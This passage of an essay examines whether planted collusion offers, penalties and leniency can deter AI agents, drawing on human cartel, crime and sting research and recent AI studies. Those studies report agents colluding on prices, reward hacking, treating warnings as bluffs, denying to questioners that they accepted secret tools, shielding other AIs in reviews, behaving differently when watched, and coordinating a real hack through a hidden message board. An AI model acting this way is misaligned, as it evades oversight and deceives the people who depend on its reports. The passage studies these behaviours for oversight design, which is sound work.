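| Fines only | 200 | 10% | 31% | 59% |
| Fines only | 1,000 | 0% | 31% | 54% |
| Fines only | 1,000 | 2% | 31% | 38% |
| Leniency | 200 | 10% | 50% | 34% |
| Leniency | 1,000 | 0% | 66% | 28% |
| Leniency | 1,000 | 2% | 75% | 25% |

With leniency and no outside detection, attempts to collude were nearly 50 percentage points lower than with no law, and about 26 points lower than with the same fine and no leniency, even though in Becker's model of crime a fine has no effect if nobody can detect the offense. Adding a 2% chance of outside detection cut attempts by 16 points under fines alone but by only 3 points under leniency, a drop that could be due to chance. The students seem to have worried more about their partners reporting them than about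 the authority catching them.

Fear of a self-interested partner doesn't explain everything, because a fine of 1,000 also reduced attempts to collude when there was no leniency or outside detection. The researchers suspect that the wording mattered, since the instructions for the version with no law never said that discussing prices was illegal. Spite may also have contributed. On 64 occasions in the version with fines only and no outside detection, one student cheated and the other did not. In eight of those cases, the student who hadn't cheated reported the cartel, despite also losing 1,000 points by doing so.

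Small fines can help a cartel. With a fine of 200, reporting cost so little that members could believably threaten to report anyone who cheated. When the researchers removed the option to report, attempts to collude fell from 59% to 32%. An overseer that penalises confessed collusion only mildly, and offers no discount to the AI that confesses, could likewise give colluders a way to enforce their deals.

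Under leniency with no outside detection, students who had discussed prices charged 7.9 on average, compared with 4.9 when there was no law. The average price over all rounds was 4.7, compared with 4.3 with no law, so customers paid more even though attempts to collude had fallen by almost two thirds. Adding the 2% chance of detection brought the average down to 3.8. Outside detection was therefore more useful than one would conclude from the number of attempts alone. Similarly, an overseer that only counted how many offers its AIs refused could miss a few very effective partnerships.

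The partner in this experiment was always real but could report the deal. For a receiver, being reported by a real partner can have the same consequences as accepting a trap. If 10% of offers are traps and 20% of genuine senders would later report the deal, accepting goes wrong 28% of the time. If the penalties are equal, a receiver should compare that 28% with its break-even share. Leniency for AIs that confess could therefore partly replace traps.

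### Larger penalties or more frequent ones

The students in Rome had to guess what a partner would do, but Friesen's (2009) *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* tested the kind of individual decision that the acceptance rule describes. In each of 30 rounds, 139 students at the University of Queensland chose between paying to comply with a regulation and risking a fine. Across many of the rounds, Friesen raised the chance of inspection and lowered the fine so that the expected fine stayed the same. Before these rounds, the students chose between safer and riskier lotteries, and 83% of them were risk-averse.

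In 16 of the rounds, complying cost more than the expected fine, so only a risk-averse student had a reason to comply. These rounds gave ten comparisons between a rare large fine and a more frequent small one. Compliance was reliably higher with the rare large fine in six comparisons, reliably lower in one, and not clearly different in three. On average, each extra percentage point of inspection probability lowered compliance by almost one percentage point, because the fine shrank to match. This agrees with Becker's prediction for risk-averse people.

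Like Becker's thief, Friesen's violators kept their gain even if an inspector caught them. A receiver that accepts a trap gains nothing, so more frequent traps reduce the expected gain from accepting offers, while more frequent inspections don't reduce the expected gain from a violation. Suppose the gain is 10 and an overseer raises the trap share from 10% to 30% while cutting the penalty from 90 to 30. The expected penalty is 9 in both cases, but the expected gain drops from 9 to 7. A risk-neutral receiver that was indifferent before will now decline.

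Studies of actual crime usually find that the chance of punishment matters more than its size, the opposite of what Friesen found. Friesen points out that these studies have to estimate the chance and size of punishment from past records, and that offenders may perceive different odds. The studies also observe different people from those in Friesen's experiment. According to Friesen, Block and Gerety ran the same antitrust experiment with students and prisoners in 1995. The students responded more to larger fines and the prisoners to a greater chance of detection, as if the prisoners were risk-seeking. But when Block and Gerety asked both groups about hypothetical gambles, their attitudes to risk did not differ.

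So an overseer can't take the best mix of traps and penalties from either body of research. It would have to measure how its own AIs weigh one against the other, and attitudes to risk may not be enough to predict this. In the rounds where complying cost more than the expected fine, women were 13 percentage points more likely to comply than men who made the same lottery choices, so some people evidently weigh considerations that the lotteries don't measure.

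### Testing the inspection game

A computer set the chance of inspection in Friesen's experiment. When inspectors decide for themselves whether to inspect, the inspection game predicts that heavier penalties will reduce inspections and leave the crime rate unchanged. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested this prediction on 196 people in Leipzig.

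The participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. The other half were inspectors, who could spend 5 points to check one person and earned 10 if that person had stolen. The penalty for a thief was either 6 points (light) or 25 (heavy). Everyone made 15 decisions under each penalty. One experiment began with the light penalty and the other with the heavy one.

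Inspectors break even when half of the people they check have stolen, so the predicted theft rate is 50% under both penalties. Thieves break even at an inspection rate of 5/6 (83%) under the light penalty and 5/25 (20%) under the heavy one. The observed ranges in the table cover the middle half of the rounds.

| Penalty | Predicted theft | Observed theft | Predicted inspection | Observed inspection |
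|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, when it came first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| Light, when it came second | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| Heavy, when it came second | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| Heavy, when it came first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |

The heavier penalty reduced inspections, as game theory predicts, but it also reduced theft. Risk aversion can't account for the fall in theft, because the predicted theft rate depends only on what inspectors gain and lose, which was the same under both penalties.

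People responded to the odds, but weakly. Under the heavy penalty, with a 40% inspection rate, a theft gained 5 points but led to an average loss of 10, so nobody should have stolen. People still stole on a third to a half of the occasions. Under the light penalty, the average loss was only about 3 points, which made stealing the better choice, but only between half and three quarters stole.

Rauhut and Junker reproduced this pattern with simulated players whose decisions were about half calculation and half random noise. They chose the form of the noise for simplicity, so other kinds of error might fit as well. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009), which analyzes the same kind of experiment with 196 subjects, adds that people learn only slowly in these situations. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut 2015) reports a later experiment with 200 people that varied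 the inspectors' rewards instead. Higher rewards reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but they also led to more inspections, contrary to the theory.

The inspectors' mistakes helped make the heavy penalty effective. When the heavy penalty came second, an inspection lost about 1 point on average, so an inspector who calculated the payoffs would have stopped until theft rose again. The human inspectors kept inspecting, a little as though they had committed to a policy. An overseer that let a program choose the number of traps that minimized each week's losses would not get this accidental benefit and would need to commit to a policy deliberately.

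### What police stings achieved

Stings produce many arrests and good publicity, so police departments have reasons to keep running them even if they don't deter crime. These incentives also make the published record hard to trust. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Sting Operations According to Crime Targeted* collects results from evaluations, government reports and professional magazines, and warns that departments may not have published their failures. The table combines these results with cases from the Center's *Negative Features of Sting Operations*.

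| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Tobacco sales to minors, California | Minors' access fell by 42% after a publicised sting, then began to rise again after a year |
| Alcohol sales to minors | Sales fell by about 20% in the first year in two studies, but another study found an increase after the sting ended |
| Trade in stolen goods | About 90% of cases led to convictions; two careful studies found less crime, but others doubted the claimed successes |
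| Drug dealing | Short-term reductions; one study found that some dealing moved elsewhere |
| Car theft, using bait cars | Temporary reductions |
| Prostitution | Many arrests, but no overall effect on clients |
| Illegal handgun supply, Chicago | A 46% reduction that lasted for the 12 months of the study |
| Illegal handgun supply, Gary | No effect |

Where researchers measured how long reductions lasted, most lasted three months to a year at best. Most of the longer reductions came from operations that combined stings with other measures, such as extra patrols, so nobody can say how much the stings contributed.

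The contrast between Chicago and Gary fits Hay's argument that stings have to be public to deter. Chicago announced its stings more widely than Gary did. But Chicago also sued gun dealers and suspended their licences, which Gary did not do, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the publicity from that of the lawsuits and suspensions.

The number of arrests is a poor measure of deterrence. One drug study found that police spent 6.6 officer hours on each arrest, while another estimated that preventing each violent crime took 802. Similarly, a developer that reported only how many AIs its traps had caught would be using the easier but less informative measure.

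The review doesn't explain why the effects fade. Police may cut back on stings once arrests become rare, as the inspection game predicts, or shopkeepers may forget and new staff may never have heard of the operation. If the effects fade because police stop running stings, planted notes could keep working for years, since an overseer can keep planting them with little effort. But if they fade because people forget or leave, the overseer would also have to make sure that each new AI knew about the traps.

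Some well-conducted studies found that stings increased the crime they targeted. A shop where undercover officers buy stolen goods gives thieves another place to sell, and a bait car gives them another car to steal. When researchers offered stolen goods for sale in bars, a high share of ordinary customers were willing to buy. But at least one careful study found no increase in crime from either of the two operations it examined, so the effect probably depends on the crime and the place.

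A planted note in the code is less likely to have this effect, because no real collusion can follow from accepting it. The risk would be greater if the trap taught the reviewer something it could use elsewhere, such as a covert way to contact other AIs.

### A drug market under police control

In 2017, police set out to undermine trust in online drug markets. Dutch police secretly took over Hansa, one of the largest markets on the dark web, on June 20. The FBI then closed AlphaBay, the largest, on July 4, and many of its traders moved to Hansa. According to *Dark Web Solutions*, a factsheet from the Dutch research institute TNO, the police had planned the sequence with this move in mind. The Dutch police recorded logins, messages and orders on Hansa until July 20, when they closed the market and announced the operation.

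A member of the Dutch police told Krebs on Security (2017), a news site about computer crime, that the aim was "breaking the trust", so that users wouldn't feel safe on any dark market. The FBI had wanted AlphaBay's users to think at first that the market's operators had run off with their money. The users would then move to another market and discover that the police were running it.

Chua (2021), in work on trust after the operation, cites a report for the European Union's drug monitoring agency which concluded that revenues and trade volumes across the markets did not seem to have fallen. Chua objects that trust matters too, because anonymous buyers and sellers can't deal without it. *A distributed resilience among darknet markets?* (Dittus, 2017) stresses that police had designed the operation to spread distrust. It found that demand appeared unchanged four months later, but also reported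 further closures, attacks on websites, attempted extortion and new doubts about whether the markets could last.

TNO examined 195 new accounts on Dream Market, which became the largest market after the closures, to see how users' behavior had changed. DutchNews.nl's *Police takeover of ‘dark web’ marketplace sends shock waves through underworld* (2017) reported that the operation had a tangible effect on illegal dealing, and that Dream Market had since grown by a third, to around 17,500 accounts. The Next Web's *Study* (2017) reported that more than half of the sellers who had moved to Dream Market took no evasive action, which fits poorly with its headline about frightened dealers.

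This is weak evidence that distrust stops trade. A seller who takes a new name loses his ratings, so those who did nothing may have been afraid but unwilling to lose their customers. The police also closed two major markets within 16 days, so it is hard to separate the effect of distrust from that of the closures. Still, an operation designed to destroy trust across these markets didn't cause the sudden collapse that is possible in the lemons model.

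Hansa also differed from a planted offer in that many of its buyers and sellers were real, while the police controlled the site where they traded. An overseer that reads all the messages between its AIs is in a similar position. If one supposedly private channel turns out to belong to the overseer, AIs have reason to doubt similar channels even when the sender is sincere.

### Ratings that kept a market alive

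Herley and Florêncio's account of stolen card numbers suggested that cheats could ruin an underground market without police help. The online drug markets had cheats too, but they also had customer ratings and held buyers' payments until the goods arrived. In *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs*, Janetos and Tilly (2017) used 572,266 reviews of 1,482 sellers to measure how much the ratings mattered on Agora, a market that ran from 2013 to 2015.

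Among well-established sellers, those with high ratings charged about 20% more than those with low ratings. Ratings made little difference to new sellers' prices, which makes sense if buyers know that a few reviews are weak evidence. Sellers with low ratings also made fewer sales and were more likely to leave.

Janetos and Tilly then fitted a model to the 824 cannabis sellers. They estimated that 23% of new sellers offered a good product, worth $18.40 a gram to a buyer, and that the others' product was worth $10.50. A buyer who couldn't tell the two kinds of seller apart would value a gram from a new seller at about $12.30. Good sellers made about $50,000 over their time on the market, compared with $4,300 for the others, because they charged higher prices and stayed longer.

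When the researchers used the model to simulate Agora without informative ratings, every seller left as soon as possible. But making the ratings only somewhat less accurate could raise total sales, because low-quality sellers stayed longer. An attack on reputation could therefore fail unless it was severe. This agrees with the online experiment by Gallo and colleagues, in which false ratings did not make the market less efficient.

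The collapse occurred in a simulation, and nobody has observed Agora without ratings. Janetos and Tilly also left out the proof that their model has only one equilibrium, so the same market might have more than one possible outcome. They suggest the model could help study "honeypot" sellers, who exist only to identify buyers. Such sellers would do more damage than the bad sellers in the model, whose product was still worth $10.50 a gram. But a police seller could also earn good ratings by delivering real drugs for a while, just as an overseer could let a few harmless deals succeed before setting a trap.

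### Where AIs may differ from these offenders

Human offenders can move elsewhere. Some drug dealers left the areas where police ran stings, and Hansa's traders moved to Dream Market. An AI that can write only to a company's code and task files has fewer places to go, so traps there may work better than the results of police stings suggest. An agent with open access to the internet has more places to go, as the drug dealers did.

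Deterrence might also wear off differently in models than in people. People forget at different times and shops replace their staff gradually, which could explain why access to tobacco slowly rose again. If training makes a model treat offers as possible traps, that tendency won't gradually fade, but the developer may replace the model in a day with one that treats offers differently.

People in these experiments made their mistakes independently. In Leipzig, 98 potential thieves each misjudged the odds in their own way, so the overall theft rate changed gradually with the penalty. Copies of one model may all misjudge the odds in the same way, so a small change in the share of offers that are traps could change the behavior of all of them or none. An overseer that expected the gradual response seen in human groups could then badly overestimate or underestimate the effect.

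Leniency depends on each party caring more about its own punishment than its partner's. In the cartel experiment, a student who reported alone shifted the whole 1,000-point fine onto the partner, and if both reported, they lost 500 points each. Either way the pair lost 1,000 points, whereas they lost nothing if both kept quiet. As with secret payoffs, only the total would matter to copies of a model that share a goal, so neither would report. The overseer would then have to rely on traps or detect the collusion without a report.

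## How AI agents respond to collusion offers and to penalties

The acceptance rule predicts that an AI will stop accepting collusion offers once it believes enough of them are traps. To test this directly, researchers could make the same offer to many copies of an AI, keep the gain and the penalty fixed, and vary only the share of traps. If the gain equalled the penalty, acceptance should drop sharply at a trap share of about 50%. Researchers could also tell some copies the share and let others learn it from experience, to see how well AIs estimate it.

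The closest recent studies measured how often agents accept offers, how penalties affect them, whether they report each other, and what they do when they think somebody is watching. These studies did not vary the share of offers that were traps.

### Offers of a secret advantage

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) gave twelve language models the chance to collude in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, a bluffing game, players lay cards face down and can challenge each other's claims about them. In Cleanup, players compete for apples that stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river.

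A model could accept a tool to share with one other player, either a private channel or secret hints. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the others. A model that accepted then chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. Neither lost anything by refusing.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer. Seven of the ten that accepted were open models, and the partners they chose always agreed. Collusion also raised scores in Liar's Bar, where players with a private channel mostly stopped challenging their partners and went from averaging about 10 points a game to 32.

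A single model that refused could block many of these alliances. GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for the secret hints 97% of the time, and Claude always refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance. In the experiment, a refusal ended the attempt, but a deployed AI could ask someone else.

Agents also offer to collude without being prompted. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents with identical costs sold goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, one agent wrote in the first round that it was "happy to coordinate who covers which niches", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Planted messages could make agents doubt offers in the private channel,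 but would do little to prevent collusion that needs no offer.

The acceptance rates from the two games probably overstate how readily the models would accept a risky invitation from another AI. The standard offer presented the tool as coming from the game's designer, so using it could reasonably seem to be within the rules. When the researchers removed this detail, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the private channel fell from 100% to 52%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 100% to zero. Acceptance rates hardly changed for the other models that had accepted the channel.

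Risk matters more when an agent has to find its own accomplice. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found that some models stayed silent to avoid detection while others found partners.

### How the wording changes the answer

Zeng and Rudzicz also described the same tools in different ways. The table shows how often six of the models accepted the private channel.

| Model | Secret and unfair | Neutral description | Ethical concerns raised | Ethical concerns and a penalty warning |
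|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 81% | 42% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 95% | 51% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 62% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns differ only in a warning about consequences such as disqualification or losing points. In the three small models at the top, this warning reduced acceptance by a third to a half, and it had a similar effect on offers of secret hints. Most larger models already refused once the offer raised ethical concerns, so the warning could hardly lower their acceptance rates further. The exception was Mixtral, a larger open model, which never accepted the hints when the offer raised only ethical concerns but accepted them 52% of the time when it also included the warning.

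The warning applied to a tool that really worked, so it lowers the gain V and doesn't test the penalty L for accepting a trap. It also didn't state the probability or size of the penalty it threatened, so nobody can calculate a break-even trap share from these rates.

The neutral column matters most to an overseer because a real colluder has no reason to call its own offer unfair. An overseer that described its planted offers as unfair would conclude that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never colludes, although the model always accepted the same channel when it was described neutrally. Sonnet 4.5 also refused fair tools that were open to every player, so its refusals weren't a reliable sign that it objected to unfairness.

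The gain depends partly on the model's instructions. When Zeng and Rudzicz stopped telling the models to maximise their survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the channel. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for the hints and 68% for the channel. The open models' acceptance rates didn't change. A trap share that deters an AI under one set of instructions may therefore be too low to deter it under another.

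Many of the rates were close to 0% or 100%, which supports the worry that copies of one model will all respond to a trap policy the same way. Anthropic saw similar uniformity in other tasks. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if neither does, its agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time. An overseer that tested one wording on many copies could get very consistent results and still learn little about how the copies would respond to other wordings.

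### Small fines in a pricing game

A warning may have less effect than an actual penalty. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested fines on agents that set prices for competing firms. Each unit cost $1 to produce, and the price would be $1.47 under full competition and $1.93 if the firms acted as a monopoly. The paper measures collusion by the profit gain, which is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. The agents ran on a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and played 300 rounds in each of 20 runs.

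In some versions, another copy of the model acted as a "Warden" that could fine the firms. The table compares the results with and without the Warden.

| Instruction to the firms | Number of firms | Price without fines | Price with fines | Profit gain without fines | Profit gain with fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 2 | $1.67 | $1.64 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Maximise profit | 3 | $1.55 | $1.63 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
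| Hint that they should collude | 2 | $1.66 | $1.69 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Hint that they should collude | 3 | $1.68 | $1.61 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Explicit order to collude | 2 | $1.78 | $1.74 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Explicit order to collude | 3 | $1.83 | $1.86 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The fines had no clear effect on the profit gain, which fell in three of the six comparisons and rose in the other three. The margins of error overlap in all six.

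The fines were too small to deter a firm that calculated its profit, so this doesn't mean that the agents ignored penalties. With two firms instructed to maximise profit, each earned about 26.8 a round under the Warden, compared with 22.3 under full competition. Fines took about 4% of profit, or 1.1. Even if competing had avoided every fine, a firm would still have earned more by colluding. The fines were small because the Warden was instructed to fine the firms as little as possible. According to the paper, other researchers found that penalties had a larger effect in a game about how much to produce.

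When the researchers told the two firms that the government was monitoring their behavior, the profit gain fell from 0.44 to 0.28, although this difference is also within the margins of error. Another model read the agents' reasoning and rated how likely they were to be colluding, on a scale from 1 to 10. Its average rating was 3.42 both with and without the monitoring. The researchers didn't publish these ratings for agents that the Warden fined.

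In a further test, the researchers altered the model's internal activity while it reasoned, which moved the profit gain from almost 0 to 0.78. A model's estimate of the probability of collusion, based on the written reasoning, stayed between 32% and 34%. An overseer therefore can't assume that an agent's written reasoning will show whether a penalty has changed its behavior.

GPT-5.4, a stronger model, responded much better to instructions. It had a profit gain of 0.20 when told only to maximise profit and 0.00 when also told to avoid collusion, so adding a warning about penalties could not improve the result. The small DeepSeek model raised its average price to $1.90 when told to avoid collusion, which hurt both customers and profits. Its results may reflect its limited ability more than how capable AIs respond to deterrence.

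### Threats that agents stop believing

A penalty can deter an AI only if the AI expects to be penalized. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how agents react to what happens to their teammates. The agents wrote code for problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. They could admit failure or, against their instructions, cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test required.

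Each agent could look at a record of its teammates' work. When the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 96% of agents cheated too. When it also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, 68% still cheated. The reversal and the penalty were reported together, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop was due to the penalty.

Warnings from an honest teammate in the team chat worked far better when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the earlier cheat. In that case, 20% of agents cheated after a warning, compared with 82% when the record showed that the system had accepted it. In another experiment where the record didn't show this, the number of cheats fell from 61 out of 80 to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two.

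Encouragement from the cheater made almost no difference. In one experiment, 54 of 84 agents cheated when the chat was silent, and 53 did when the cheating teammate recommended the method. This recommendation is the closest thing in Vaid's experiments to a collusion offer, but the agents didn't need a partner to cheat. They could copy the method from the record without trusting whoever wrote it.

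Clark, in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472*, describes an experiment with a larger group, in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical problems. The agents were told that the system would detect any attempt to bypass its checks and give no credit for it. After the group had solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the automatic checker. Within 27 minutes, agents had used the flaw to get false proofs accepted for the other 34. Some of these agents had concluded that the threat was a bluff after seeing false proofs pass the checker.

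An overseer that plans to announce its traps should therefore probably do so before its AIs have seen collusion succeed. It also has to penalize collusion where other AIs can see it, because otherwise successful collusion will be the only evidence they have.

### Which agents report

The DeepMind agents could report the cheating as well as join in. Clark gives the following breakdown of the 100 agents:

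- 9 used the flaw without hesitation.
- 5 hesitated at first and then used it.
- 24 refused and protested, for instance by warning others or filing reports.
- 62 never knew about it.

Of the 38 agents that knew, 14 cheated and 24 objected. If agents reacted to collusion offers in the same proportions, and every objector reported the offer, most senders would do better not to make one. With the gain of 10 and loss of 30 used earlier, the average offer would lose about 15. But the agents all shared one environment and saw each other's work, so the experiment is closer to a single observation than to 100 independent ones.

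The objectors also failed to stop the cheating. Nobody monitored the channel for reports, and the agents had no way to remove false proofs or penalise whoever posted them. If reports have no consequences, a sender risks nothing when a receiver reports it.

Most of the models Vaid tested copied cheats that had been accepted, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, reporting a bad test is easier than informing on a teammate, and Vaid notes that other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5 did.

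Heavy penalties could make AIs less willing to report each other. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests of seven models by researchers at two University of California campuses. The results suggest that an AI that manages another may review it inaccurately if a bad review could get the other AI shut down. If the reviewer in the software company did this, the staff might receive more reports by promising to retrain the writing AI instead of deleting it.

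An overseer can't rely on AIs to report themselves either. In cases where four newer models had accepted a secret tool described in neutral terms, Zeng and Rudzicz asked each model whether it had accepted. When the questioner could see only the model's answer, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied it, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did, and Claude Opus 5 never did. When the questioner could check the record, almost all the denials disappeared.

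In half of these cases, the researchers also told the models that they would lose 10 points if the questioner established that they had accepted. This warning had no consistent effect. Denials of having accepted the private channel rose from 13% to 40% for GPT-5.6 Sol and fell from 47% to 13% for GPT-5.5, though these rates come from only 15 cases per model. The results suggest that leniency for AIs that confess will work better if the overseer has records to check their confessions against.

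### Working out which source lies

An AI that receives offers has to estimate how many of them are traps. Anthropic tested a related skill by giving a model ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, that depended on things it couldn't observe. Four other agents sent the model partly overlapping reports. One agent lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the model that any source might be unreliable. It could find the liar only by noticing which reports contradicted the others.

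Newer models did better. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. So the best model could become suspicious without being told to and work out which source to distrust.

Estimating the trap share would be harder than the listener's task in Anthropic's test. The listener had several reports about the same facts, but a reviewer that receives a note usually has only the note. The liar in the test also kept the same identity throughout, whereas an overseer can plant an offer in the name of an AI that has always been sincere. An overseer therefore can't use results on this test to judge how accurate an AI's estimate of the trap share would be.

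### When models think somebody is watching

An AI acts on the share of offers it believes are traps, which may be far from the real share. Suppose an AI has a break-even share of 30%, and 40% of the offers it receives are traps. If it believes that only 10% are traps, it will accept every offer, and 60% of its acceptances will lead to real collusion. If it believes that 60% are traps, it will decline every offer, and would keep declining even if the overseer quietly stopped planting traps. The real share deters an AI only by changing what it believes, for instance through experience or reading.

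Zeng and Rudzicz tested one such belief with four newer models. They told a model that an outside evaluator could see whether it accepted the tool, told it that the evaluator couldn't, or didn't mention an evaluator. They recorded the decision in every case, so the conditions differed only in what they told the model about observation. Each figure in the table is based on 50 offers.

| Model and offer | No evaluator mentioned | Evaluator can see | Evaluator can't see |
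|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hints described as unfair | 68% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5, hints described as unfair | 28% | 2% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5, channel described as unfair | 100% | 20% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5, neutral hints | 100% | 22% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, neutral channel | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, either tool, neutral | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol responded much as a deterrence model would predict. It accepted the unfair hints about half as often when the evaluator could see, and as often as before when the evaluator couldn't. Claude Sonnet 5 refused at any mention of an evaluator, regardless of what the evaluator could see, possibly because the mention made it treat the offer as a test. The two GPT models always accepted neutral offers, even under observation, perhaps because nothing in the description suggested that accepting was wrong.

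Small changes in wording also had large effects. The researchers used five versions of each prompt, with different names and phrasing. When the evaluator could see, Claude Opus 5 accepted the unfair channel every time in one version and never in the other four, so the 20% average in the table doesn't match its behavior in any version.

Other measurements suggest that models act differently when they recognise a test. Zeng and Rudzicz cite 2025 work by Schoen and colleagues that found this awareness can suppress covert actions. But awareness doesn't always improve behaviour. Zeng and Rudzicz also cite a case in which an agent recognised a benchmark and looked for its answer key.

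Suppose an AI accepts every collusion offer it thinks is genuine and 20% of those it thinks are traps. It recognises 70% of traps and mistakes 10% of genuine offers for traps. It therefore accepts 44% of traps but 92% of genuine offers. An overseer that used the traps to estimate how often the AI colludes would get less than half the true rate. The traps deter collusion only when the AI mistakes a genuine offer for a trap, which prevents 8% of genuine deals.

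More realistic traps would improve both the estimate and the deterrence. Google DeepMind's *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* describes tests of this general kind, which give a model an opportunity to pursue instrumental goals (goals that help with many others). If the AI in the illustration recognised only 10% of traps and mistook 10% of genuine offers for traps, it would accept 92% of both, and the overseer's estimate would be right. Because the AI could not reliably tell the two apart, raising the share of traps could make it decline genuine offers too.

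### Invitations on a hidden message board

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI invited one another to join a real attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how they used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the hack over several days. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says that about 1,200 agents used the board. Within four hours, they had a method for cheating on the hacking test they were taking. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats.

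At least one agent refused to join. A reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, quoted its reasoning. The agent thought that another agent probably controlled a certain Hugging Face account and had uploaded malicious datasets, and it judged the activity malicious. This explains why it refused, but doesn't establish whether it also suspected that the invitation was staged. An AI that refuses because an act is harmful would refuse whatever share of offers were traps, so its refusal is not evidence that traps deter collusion.

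To find out whether doubt held any agents back, investigators would have to search the agents' reasoning for questions about who really wrote the messages. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and the company could redact their report. One LessWrong commenter objected to the restrictive access terms and called for the kind of independence that official accident investigators have.

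The incident also shows that agents can know they are in a test and collude anyway. These agents were trying to fool a scoring system, so they had reason to expect that their work would be evaluated. A trap depends on a narrower belief, that the invitation may be fake and that accepting it will bring a penalty. One agent in the DeepMind experiment guessed that the whole exercise was a test of its alignment, and demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats. Others thought the threatened penalty was a bluff and cheated. To predict whether traps will deter an AI, an overseer therefore needs to know who the AI thinks it is dealing with and what it expects to happen if it accepts, as well as whether it thinks it is in a test.
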